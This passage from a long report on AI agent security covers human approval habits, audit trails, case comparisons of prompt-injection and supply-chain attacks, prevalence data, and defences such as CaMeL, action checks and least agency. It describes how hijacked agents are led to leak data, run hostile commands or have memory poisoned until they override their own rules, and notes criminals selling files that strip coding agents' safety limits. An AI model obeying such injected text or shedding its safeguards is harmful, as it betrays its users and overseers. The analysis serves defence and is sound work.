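### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so neither figure proves that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do not accept everything the agent proposes. But a developer may reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with security, such as wanting a different design.

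Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, lists such a decline as a hypothesis to test, and Anthropic's result supports it. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

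Anthropic had an interest in this result because it published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

People without a software background did better in a different test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the seven. A second group decided only on actions that a model passed on to them, which included all seven, and approved 46% of the seven.

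A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that the agent asked about. Asking people to set limits beforehand therefore did little to stop these actions, because most participants put off the decision.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it read private messages. The session took about 11 minutes, and Yan described each action in plain language. Real prompts can be much harder to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that many coding tools show the raw command, which typically means little to people without technical knowledge.

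*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence over a longer period, from code reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked changes written by AI agents. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not rule out that the agents had simply improved. Reviewing code also takes much more thought than answering a permission prompt.

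These studies partly support extending HAT-Lab's result to approvals. People authorised many harmful or unrequested actions even when the request described them accurately. But none of these studies involved an attacker, so the approval rate for requests written by a compromised agent remains unknown. Such requests can also misdescribe the action, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit automation bias.

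### What the audit trail shows

A person's approval can make an attack look even more legitimate in the records. In the invented fraud, the log would accurately record the payments agent's request, the attacker's account number, the finance officer's name and the time of approval. An investigator would conclude that the officer had authorised the payment, and might suspect them of negligence or fraud.

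The log might omit the agent's assurance that the bank details matched the supplier record, which was why the officer agreed. It might also omit the invoice text that had led the office manager's assistant to change that record. Without these, the investigator could not tell whether the officer had been deceived or had been careless or dishonest.

A logged approval is also poor evidence that the person understood the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects on files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about approving an action and then finding that the agent had done something different from what they expected.

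Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. If the agent later runs a hostile command under either setting, a log could accurately record that the user had permitted it, even though the user never saw it.

To reconstruct the deception, an investigator would need to know what the agent had read before it made the request, the exact wording the person saw and what the agent then did. The time between the request and the click could also help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests monitoring that flags low-quality approvals, and an approval two seconds after a long request would be an obvious one to flag. A slow approval is harder to interpret. The reviewers Yu and colleagues studied took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in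 their later ones, yet they commented less in the later ones. They probably took longer to respond because the changes had spent more time waiting in a queue.

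## What the cases share and where they differ

None of the six cases went through all four stages of the kill chain in order. The Cline compromise came closest, probably going through the first three in sequence, but no agent asked a person to approve anything. The table lists the stages each case reached, in the order they occurred. The three incidents in which instructions arrived as software have separate rows because they ended so differently.

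| Case | Stages, in order | Harm | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Goal hijack | No known victims | Demonstration against a real product |
| Agentjacking | Goal hijack, tool misuse, hostile code | None known; harmless test code ran at over 100 organisations | Demonstration on real organisations' agents |
| Amazon Q extension | Supply chain; the code never reached the agent | None, according to AWS | Real attack that failed |
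| AIR's landing-page skill | Supply chain, goal hijack, tool misuse | Users' email addresses went to AIR | Demonstration on real users |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Supply chain, goal hijack, attempted tool misuse | None | Real attack, blocked on one computer |
| Cline | Goal hijack and tool misuse (both probable), supply chain | Developers received OpenClaw unasked, in about 4,000 downloads | Real attack |
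| Security-testing agents | Hostile code, without a goal hijack | None | Controlled experiment |
| HAT-Lab | Goal hijack in most tasks, then human trust | None | Controlled experiment |

Three rows record real attacks, and the only documented harm to users is some unwanted software. Researchers showed or argued that more serious outcomes, such as a hostile update to millions of code editors, could have happened.

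The supply-chain stage has no fixed place in the sequence. It came first when the attacker got in through a trusted component, as with the skill and the AGENTS.md file. In the Cline case it came last, because the attacker used a published package to reach Cline's users.

Human-agent trust exploitation appears only in HAT-Lab, where the researchers set it up. In the real attacks, the agent or build system could already act alone, so the attacker did not need to trick anyone into approving an action. HAT-Lab's transport task combined three stages: a tool supplied hostile instructions, the agent distorted a fare, and the participant accepted the result. But the supply chain stage came first, and the agent did not misuse a tool.

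The cases are most alike in how the attacker got in and what access they used. Most began through a channel designed to accept input from strangers, such as a mailbox, an error-reporting service or a public issue tracker. The agent usually already had the access the attack needed. Copilot could read the company's files, and the coding agents could install packages. The Amazon Q attack is the main exception, because it required a token for Amazon's own repository.

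The four stages are therefore more useful as a list of mechanisms an attacker can combine than as a sequence. A company that watched for a goal hijack and expected the other stages to follow would have had no warning of the Amazon Q release. However, six cases are too few to rule out a complete four-stage attack, and a larger collection of cases exists.

### Thirty-six incidents and studies

Brodt and colleagues list 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. For each, they record which of their seven stages the attack reached, and usually how. EchoLeak, for example, reached four. The email was the initial access, and the stolen data was the final outcome. They also count persistence, because the email stayed in the mailbox until a search retrieved it, and privilege escalation, because Copilot automatically mixed retrieved text into its context.

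EchoLeak reaches only one stage of the OWASP-based chain, so a count of stages depends heavily on the model behind it.

The paper gives the number of attacks that reached at least four stages as "at least twenty-one" in the abstract and "at least fifteen" in the introduction, but the rows of its table add up to 22. Fifteen is the correct number for 2025 and 2026 alone, which may explain the introduction's figure.

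| Period | Entries | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Share with four or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 61% |

Most of the growth came between 2023 and 2024, but 2023 has only three entries. The later rise from 58% to 71% amounts to about three extra attacks among the 21, which could easily be chance.

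The longest attacks reached five stages. One was Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated against email assistants in March 2024. A hostile email made an assistant leak data and copy the hostile text into its outgoing mail, where other assistants would read it. Greshake and colleagues had described this possibility a year earlier.

The coding is generous in places. Every entry has a way in and an outcome, and 33 of the 36 have something under privilege escalation. In all 13 four-stage attacks, the stage added to these three was either persistence or spread to other systems. Persistence often meant only that the hostile text stayed where the attacker had put it until a search found it. Brodt and colleagues call this weaker kind retrieval-dependent persistence. If it is not counted, 17 attacks still reach at least four stages, making up 42% of the 2024 entries and 57% of the later ones,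 so the increase remains but the level is lower.

The privilege-escalation column is also imprecise. It should list only jailbreaks, but for EchoLeak it lists the automatic mixing of retrieved text, which is how Copilot normally worked.

Nearly all the entries are researchers' demonstrations, many of them against commercial products. The table therefore shows what researchers could do, and chose to publish, as agents gained memory and tools, and is not evidence that criminals' attacks grew longer. The clearest financial loss in the table came in November 2024, when somebody persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Even this case was unusual, because Freysa's creators had invited the public to try. The attack took only three stages, so a profitable attack does not need a long chain.

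The table contains little about human approval, which is not one of the seven stages. One attack on the coding tool Cursor appears under privilege escalation as an "approval bypass". In another entry, Notion's assistant saved its edits before the user could approve them. The paper otherwise mentions approval only as a defence. The 36 entries provide no basis for estimating how often a deceived person approves a hijacked agent's request.

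Brodt and colleagues have no supply-chain stage either. They count a malicious MCP server and a malicious skill file as initial access, but a back door that Copilot inserted into a software project as lateral movement. This fits the six cases, where a hostile component could come at the beginning or the end of an attack.

### How common the attacks are in use

Demonstrations are much easier to find than real attacks. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The figures on actual use cover different things, from hidden text on web pages to products for sale on criminal forums.

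**Instructions on web pages.** Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web. They looked for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. This left 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million pages. They found more through two search engines that index internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

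Most of these instructions served purposes other than theft. The sites' own operators wrote about 80% of those in the web archive. The most common type told the model to return random numbers. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content, about 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation.

The instructions also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained such instructions. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, at 8%. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

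These results are weak evidence about careful attackers. The search could find only familiar wording, and the text in EchoLeak and agentjacking was written to look like ordinary correspondence or technical advice. A web archive also leaves out private mailboxes, where an attack on an office assistant would probably arrive.

Google published a similar scan in April 2026 and found that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan left out most social media, and Google did not give the number of pages behind the percentage. Some of the instructions were to delete all files on the user's machine, and a few were aimed at stealing data. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025, which suggests attackers had not yet adopted them on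 a large scale.

Some sites do have a clear criminal purpose. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a fraudulent advertisement with hidden text that tells an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such text fooling an ad-checking system in use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Like the two scans, these reports document attempts.

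Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) shows the steepest increase, in malicious prompts flagged by a filter. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts, which implies roughly 0.2% in March. Detections of short malicious prompts stayed broadly stable.

This figure counts text that a security product classified as malicious, not successful attacks or affected companies. It also does not measure indirect injection directly. Check Point Research infers a rise in indirect injection from the length of the prompts, because agents often process long web pages and documents that may contain hidden instructions. The inference is plausible, but a long text also gives a filter more chances to raise a false alarm, and three months is a short period.

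Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools sold by subscription on criminal forums, starting at about $150 a month. They generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for the victim's agent. Calendar invitations can be especially convenient for attackers because some calendars add them automatically, and an assistant may then summarise them without any action by the user.

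Proofpoint had not yet seen criminals use such hidden instructions regularly or at scale. It suspects they have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. A seller who advertises a product expects customers, but the product may not work. In one of Proofpoint's examples, the instruction was in a part of the PDF that an agent might never process.

Check Point Research also found criminals selling ready-made CLAUDE.md files, which buyers install to remove the safety limits from their own coding agents. These sales are evidence that attackers use AI, but not that they hijack other people's agents.

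The best evidence that these techniques are in regular use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. When a reader clicks the button, the assistant receives an instruction to save a note in its memory, for example that the company is a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

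This is memory poisoning by ordinary businesses, and freely available tools make it easy. The count covers prompts and companies, so the number of people whose assistants saved such a note is unknown. The harm to any one user may be small, such as a biased recommendation, but a thief could use the same method to make a hijack last.

These figures show that many people are trying to influence agents, that most attempts are crude, and that some criminals are preparing more serious ones. They do not measure how many organisations have had an agent hijacked, and successful attacks may be missing from the record because a hijacked agent's actions can look authorised in the victim's logs.

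### The case for a linear chain

A kill chain gives people from different fields a common vocabulary. AI researchers and security teams have often used different terms for the same problem, and Brodt and colleagues hope that familiar stages will help them work together. Security staff may never have studied prompt injection, but they already know what persistence is and why it makes an intrusion harder to clean up.

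The chain also helps designers consider what happens after an injection succeeds. Designers who assume that hostile text will sometimes get through can check whether the application has a memory where the text could persist, or access to other systems that it could reach. An application with neither is a lower risk, even if its model is just as vulnerable to injection. The chain can also expose gaps in research. Brodt and colleagues found many proposed defences against the first two stages of their chain, but only three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

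Some stages do depend on earlier ones. An agent must read an instruction before it can follow it. Remote control over a longer period requires instructions that survive from one step to the next, and both attacks in the 36-entry table that achieved such control through prompts also had persistence. Where one stage depends on another in this way, blocking the earlier stage also prevents the later one.

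### The case against it

The dependencies cover only part of the chain, and attackers often skip the rest. None of the 36 attacks reached more than five of the seven stages, and only one included reconnaissance. So Hutchins and colleagues' argument that one mitigation can break the whole chain does not easily apply to these attacks.

An attacker may not need to persuade the model. Check Point Research found a since-patched flaw in Claude Code that let a settings file run an attacker's command as soon as the tool opened a project, before the developer had a chance to read the file. In the OWASP-based chain, this attack starts at the third stage.

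Attacks can also loop. In another of Check Point's experiments, an attacker with no special privileges sent a series of ordinary messages to an OpenClaw agent on the chat service Discord. The agent gradually filled its long-term memory with notes it trusted, until it ranked the attacker's requests above its own rules. It then ran a command presented as a system update, which gave the attacker control of the computer. It had refused the same command before its memory was corrupted.

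In this attack, each message changed the agent's memory a little, which affected how the agent treated the next message, so the goal hijack did not happen at any single moment. Persistence came before the harmful action and made it possible. A defender who tested only the final command on a fresh copy of the agent would have seen a refusal and concluded that the agent was safe.

Some criminal attacks also loop. GlassWorm, a self-spreading program that hides in extensions for developers' tools, copied itself into MCP packages across more than 150 code repositories. Each infected package can start the chain again with a new victim.

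A linear chain fits especially poorly when the attacker begins with valid access. The Discord user was allowed to talk to the agent. In at least three of the 36 entries, including Freysa, the attacker used the application directly. An employee who wants to misuse the company's assistant already has access to it, and a defence focused on text from outsiders may never examine the employee's requests. By the last step, the publisher of the unauthorised Cline release also had valid access through a working token, and the attack no longer involved an agent.

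Other attacks also stop relying on the agent partway through. In two demonstrations in the table, against Anthropic's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin, prompt injection led the agent to run conventional malware, which then handled remote control and persistence. Brodt and colleagues note that such malware can start a separate kill chain, against which defenders need their ordinary security tools.

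Truong-Le and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by sorting attacks according to their main mechanism. They record each attack's insertion point, activation condition and persistence as separate properties, which can occur in any combination. Their results also show that a narrow focus on injection can mislead. Prompt injection appears in the most papers, but attacks through tools, MCP and the agent's actions make up the largest share of the distinct attacks they identified. However, a list of properties is less useful to a defender deciding where to intervene.

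The chain is most useful when a defender applies it to one system and asks which stages an attacker would need. To steal an email through the meeting assistant, an attacker needs to get text into the mailbox and have the assistant send a message, so a ban on new skills would not affect this attack. Human-agent trust exploitation would become a necessary stage only if the office manager approved every outgoing message herself, because the attacker would then need her approval too.

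## Ways to stop the chain at each stage

A defender can make the model more likely to ignore hostile text, or design the system around it so that a hijacked agent can do little harm. Developers publish detailed success rates for the first approach. The second has been measured less, but some of its protections work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

### Goal hijack: training and filters

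Developers train models to ignore instructions that arrive in tool results, and many also filter those results. Anthropic describes both in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July 2026. In many of its products, filters called probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The table shows two of the report's tests.

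| Test | Model | Success rate per attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Coding, no probes | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Coding, with probes | Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |

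The security firm Gray Swan built its benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. Participants in a competition looked for text that would make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks that worked well across different models. It therefore measures resistance to strong existing attacks, and an attacker who targeted Opus 5 specifically might do better.

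Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some, so any advantage would have gone to the competitors. The best competing model was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. The comparison did not include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4, so the companies' current ranking may differ.

Repeated attempts helped the attacker less than expected. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20%. The successes were probably concentrated in certain scenarios, so a company can't judge its own risk from the average. It would need to know whether its use of an agent resembles one of those scenarios.

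The coding test used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, and then made 200 attempts on each against Opus 5. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. The successes were spread over 13 scenarios, so an attacker who kept trying would have got through in about a third of the 40 scenarios. The previous model, Opus 4.8, failed at least once in 23 scenarios under the same settings.

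Anthropic considers this test generous to the attacker, because a real attacker rarely knows the exact setup and risks discovery with each attempt. But Shade had learned from older models, and it might have been more effective if it had practised against Opus 5 itself.

Attack success rates also vary greatly with the kind of work. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Anthropic's safeguards lowered that 78.6% only to 57.1%.

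Newer models have improved here too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 controlled a browser in Anthropic's own software. But graphical interfaces are still a weak point for some models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model released in October, roughly matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers. It did worse than the larger 5.5 models on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of graphical computer use. Haiku 5.5 can work as a subordinate coding agent for Opus 5.5, so a company that tests only the main model could overlook the cheaper one that reads the hostile text.

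Attack success rates have clearly fallen over a year, although the tests have changed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in 2025 that attackers in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included. However, Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. It also refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic tested as agents. Resistance to injection therefore gives little assurance that an agent will refuse malicious requests from an employee or customer who can instruct it directly.

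Filters that stop known attacks often fail against attackers who can adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

Training and filtering are still worthwhile because they stop many attacks with little downside for the customer, mainly false alarms on legitimate mail. But even a very low failure rate matters when an attacker can send the same text to many people. If assistants behaved like Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test, where 0.2% of attempts succeeded, an email that reached 10,000 employees' assistants would hijack about 20 assistants.

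### Tool misuse: keeping untrusted text out of the plan

A different approach assumes the model will sometimes obey hostile text and prevents that text from choosing any actions. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

Suppose the office manager asks her assistant to book a meeting on the day her supplier prefers and email him a confirmation. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model receives her request and the list of tools, but never the supplier's message. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest email, extracts the preferred day, creates a calendar event and sends a confirmation to the supplier's address in her contacts.

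Ordinary software then runs this program. The supplier's email contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the manager's bank correspondence to a stranger. A second model reads the email, but it has no tools and can return only a date. If the sentence misleads this model, the meeting could end up on the wrong day. The bank correspondence still isn't forwarded, because the program has no step that forwards mail and the email can't add one.

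CaMeL also tracks where each value came from. Here, the date came from the supplier's email and the recipient's address from the manager's contacts. Before each action, the software checks these origins against rules set by the system's owner. One rule might let the assistant send mail only to addresses the manager supplied or has in her contacts. If she had asked it to reply to whatever address the supplier gave in his message, the software would have stopped and asked her first.

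A similar rule would have caught the invented fraud, because the new bank account number came from the attacker's invoice.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat programs. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. These figures date from 2025, and newer models have long overtaken the ones tested. Anthropic says its models have since reached the top of most public injection benchmarks. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how well a model recognises an attack, so the argument for it is less dated than its scores.

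The design suits tasks that someone can plan without reading the untrusted material. It fits the task in the agentjacking attack less well, because the right steps depended on the contents of the error reports. CaMeL could refuse to install any package named in an error report, but that would also block some genuine repairs. Somebody also has to write the rules, and overly strict rules send more approval requests to people who may already be approving too many.

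Later designs try to make this approach more flexible. Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, labels data according to how trustworthy and how confidential it is. The agent can keep planning as it works, but the system blocks consequential actions that untrusted data has influenced. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, from 2026, extends the idea to agents that operate a graphical interface. The planner writes every possible branch of the plan before the agent looks at the screen. In tests, agents built this way kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The plan limits which actions the agent can take, but an attacker can still alter what appears on the screen so that the agent takes a legitimate branch at the wrong time.

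### Checking each action before it happens

Companies that can't plan every task in advance can check the agent's actions one at a time. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) describes what a system for this should do. The system should sit between the agent and its tools, record the session so far, and compare each requested action with the company's rules and the user's original request. It can then allow, block, change or postpone the action, or ask for further authorisation.

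AARM sorts actions into four groups:

- Forbidden actions, such as deleting a production database, which the system always blocks.
- Actions that the rules allow but the context makes suspicious. An agent may read customer records and may send email, but the system should stop it from sending email outside the company straight after reading those records.
- Actions that the rules normally block but the context justifies, such as deleting database records after the user has asked the agent to clean up test data.
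- Actions that the system can't yet judge, such as changing a credential outside the usual maintenance hours. The system holds these until it has more information.

The second group addresses the harmful sequences of calls that Trend Micro described, in which no single call looks wrong. It requires the hardest judgement, because the system has to work out what the user meant. If the user asked for software errors to be fixed, for example, running a diagnostic package could seem appropriate. If another language model makes this judgement, the attacker's text may mislead that model too.

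Errico proposes four places to put the check: a gateway that tool requests pass through, the agent's own code, the operating system's kernel, or the vendor's product. The choice affects what information the system receives. A gateway for MCP requests would miss a command that a coding agent runs in its own shell. A monitor in the kernel would detect the command but have much less information about why the agent ran it.

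The system also records each action with its context, the decision and the outcome, in a form that reveals later tampering. These records would help an investigator who otherwise has only a series of permitted actions. However, AARM is a specification that Errico offers as a common standard for products companies have yet to build, so its value against real attacks is still unproven. Anthropic's auto mode is a related check already in use. It combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past one check on the way in and another on the way out. If the same routine wording can get past both, the checks are less independent than they sound.

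Checking an agent's permissions for each request, rather than only at startup, could also block an attack. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a support agent uses a third-party scheduling component and checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker later compromises the component, and the agent keeps using its old authorisation to access customers' accounts.

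Their guidance also shows why the system must identify who is asking. In another example, someone outside the IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. This is another confused deputy problem, and checking only the agent's permissions would not catch it.

### Giving agents less to misuse

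OWASP's principle of least agency is to give an agent only the autonomy its task needs. It goes further than least privilege, which concerns what a program can access. For example, the meeting assistant may need access to the calendar but not the freedom to cancel the manager's other meetings. Under this principle, Cline's triage agent would not have had a shell.

An agent with fewer tools completes fewer tasks alone, and someone has to decide in advance what each task requires. Anthropic also tries to train restraint into the model, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or exceed its limits. That training is useful against accidents, but removing a tool limits the agent more firmly.

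Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use stolen access. The six agencies recommend replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when a job is complete, and granting extra rights only for the subtask that needs them. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges, and any authority it passes to another agent should expire.

In the Cline case, more than two weeks probably passed between the theft of the token and its use, so a token that lasted an hour would have expired before the attacker used it. Short-lived credentials would not have helped in EchoLeak, where Copilot used its valid access during an employee's session.

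Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, turns these principles into a quick test for designers. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, which usually means human approval.

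The meeting assistant has all three properties. The manager could remove the first by limiting it to mail from colleagues, or keep them all and approve each outgoing message herself. The rule counts changing data as well as sending it, so it covers sabotage, which Willison's lethal trifecta leaves out. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. An attacker could deface a public website through an agent that reads public comments and edits the site, even though the agent has no access to secrets.

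Applying the rule also requires an accurate picture of the system. Considered alone, Cline's triage agent might have passed because it had almost no secrets, but it shared a build cache with the release process. Memory can create a similar hidden connection, since untrusted text saved in one session may return in another that appears to have only trusted input.

### Keeping hostile components out

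A company can pin a component, which means recording the exact version it has approved and refusing any other until someone reviews it. Pinning works best with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. For an MCP server, the pin should include the tool descriptions, because the WhatsApp attack relied on a description that changed after the user had approved it. A program that compared the new text with the old could have prompted the user to approve the change.

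Pinning delays security fixes as well as attacks, so a company that never reviews its pins will keep running versions with old flaws. It also protects only what the pin covers. Pinning AIR's skill would have helped only if the pin had covered the outside page with the setup instructions.

Signatures let a user check who released a component and whether anyone has altered it since. They would not have exposed the malicious version of the Amazon Q extension, because the attacker's code entered Amazon's own release process and would have received a genuine signature. A record of how a package was built can reveal more. A package manager that required one could have rejected the unauthorised Cline release, which had none.

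The six agencies recommend a register of trusted third-party components and a regularly checked list of approved tools and versions. They also want tool descriptions to follow a standard format without persuasive language. This would make some poisoned descriptions easier to spot, though attackers can also write instructions to the model in neutral language.

A sandbox limits the damage when a hostile component gets in anyway. It should have no valuable credentials and only the network access the task needs. Limiting network access is awkward for coding agents because they have to download packages, so blocking the network can stop legitimate work. The sandbox also has to contain everything the agent starts, which Codex's sandbox failed to do in Forever Security's test.

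Projects that publish software also need to ensure that an agent that reads public input shares nothing with the process that holds the release credentials. In Cline's case, that would have meant separate caches, and separate publishing accounts for experimental and regular versions. A change GitHub made to its cache in June 2026 enforces part of this separation automatically. The rest takes extra build time and administration, which is a small burden for a project with millions of users.

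The case for these supply-chain measures comes mostly from analysing past incidents. This provides reasonable evidence that a measure would have blocked a particular route, but much weaker evidence of how many attackers would have found another route.

### Fewer approvals, and an accurate display

More warnings are unlikely to fix human approval. Even HAT-Lab's strongest alert led people to report something unusual in only a quarter of tasks, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Errico adds that agents can take hundreds of actions a minute, far more than anyone can review.

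Human attention is better saved for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo. The agencies give system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples. They recommend classifying actions by likely impact and reversibility, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an attacker who hijacks the agent could otherwise have it classify a harmful action as routine.

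Automated checks can deal with many of the remaining requests. The check Anthropic tested did much better than its human testers, but it would still let about one in nine dangerous commands through. For actions of moderate importance, the agencies suggest having several agents approve the action. This helps only if the agents have separate sources of information, unlike the two in the invented fraud.

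The person approving an action also needs to see what the agent will actually do. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval requests or showed the user one action while the system carried out another. A separate component that the agent can't write to should therefore build the approval request from the actual tool call. The agent's explanation can appear below it, clearly marked as the agent's.

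In the invented fraud, such a display would show the finance officer the amount and the account number. If it also tracked where the data came from, as CaMeL does, it could show that the account number had changed that morning because of an email from outside the company. The officer would then have a specific reason to ring the supplier on a number from an older record.

Showing the user an accurate description of the request works less well for commands, because the user may still not know what a command will do. In those cases, a sandbox or a way to undo the changes will usually protect the user better than another request for approval.

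### The joint guidance of April 2026

The six agencies' recommendations above come from their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) followed the next day.

The most important advice in the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is about whether to use an agent at all. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. Before automating a repetitive task, an organisation should also consider whether it could simplify or drop the task.

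Many companies have already gone well beyond this. An office assistant that searches an employee's mail and files is designed to handle sensitive material, and so is a coding agent on a developer's computer. A company that followed the advice strictly would have to give up much of what vendors now sell.

For organisations that go ahead, the agencies recommend giving agents little access and autonomy at first and increasing both as experience grows. The organisation should be able to withdraw that access and restore an earlier state when something goes wrong. An agent that is unsure should stop and pass the matter to a person. Logs should cover the agent's tool calls, memory and retrieved information as well as its final answers, and the agent should have no write access to the logs.

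The agencies acknowledge that logs of long tasks become very large and repetitive, and that when several agents work together, it can be hard to find the one that caused an error. They also describe existing security tools and standards for agents as immature. But their document contains more than a hundred recommendations, and a small company would struggle to tell from it which to adopt first. The limits on tasks and on access are the best candidates, because they reduce the harm from attacks that nobody has anticipated.

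The agencies do not oppose agents. In a July follow-up on cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep exploring and adopting AI to improve their security. AI Now, by contrast, advises against using agents for cyber defence at all.

### One measure for each case

For each of the earlier cases, the table gives one measure that would probably have stopped the attack, or at least its main harm. "Documented" means the measure did stop the attack, or the organisation involved identified its absence as the cause. "Inferred" means the conclusion is based on how the attack worked and has not been tested on the original system. Only two of the eight measures are documented.

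| Case | Measure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Keep email from unknown outsiders out of searches about internal matters | Inferred; Reddy and Gujral make this argument |
| Agentjacking | Let the agent install only packages on an approved list | Inferred |
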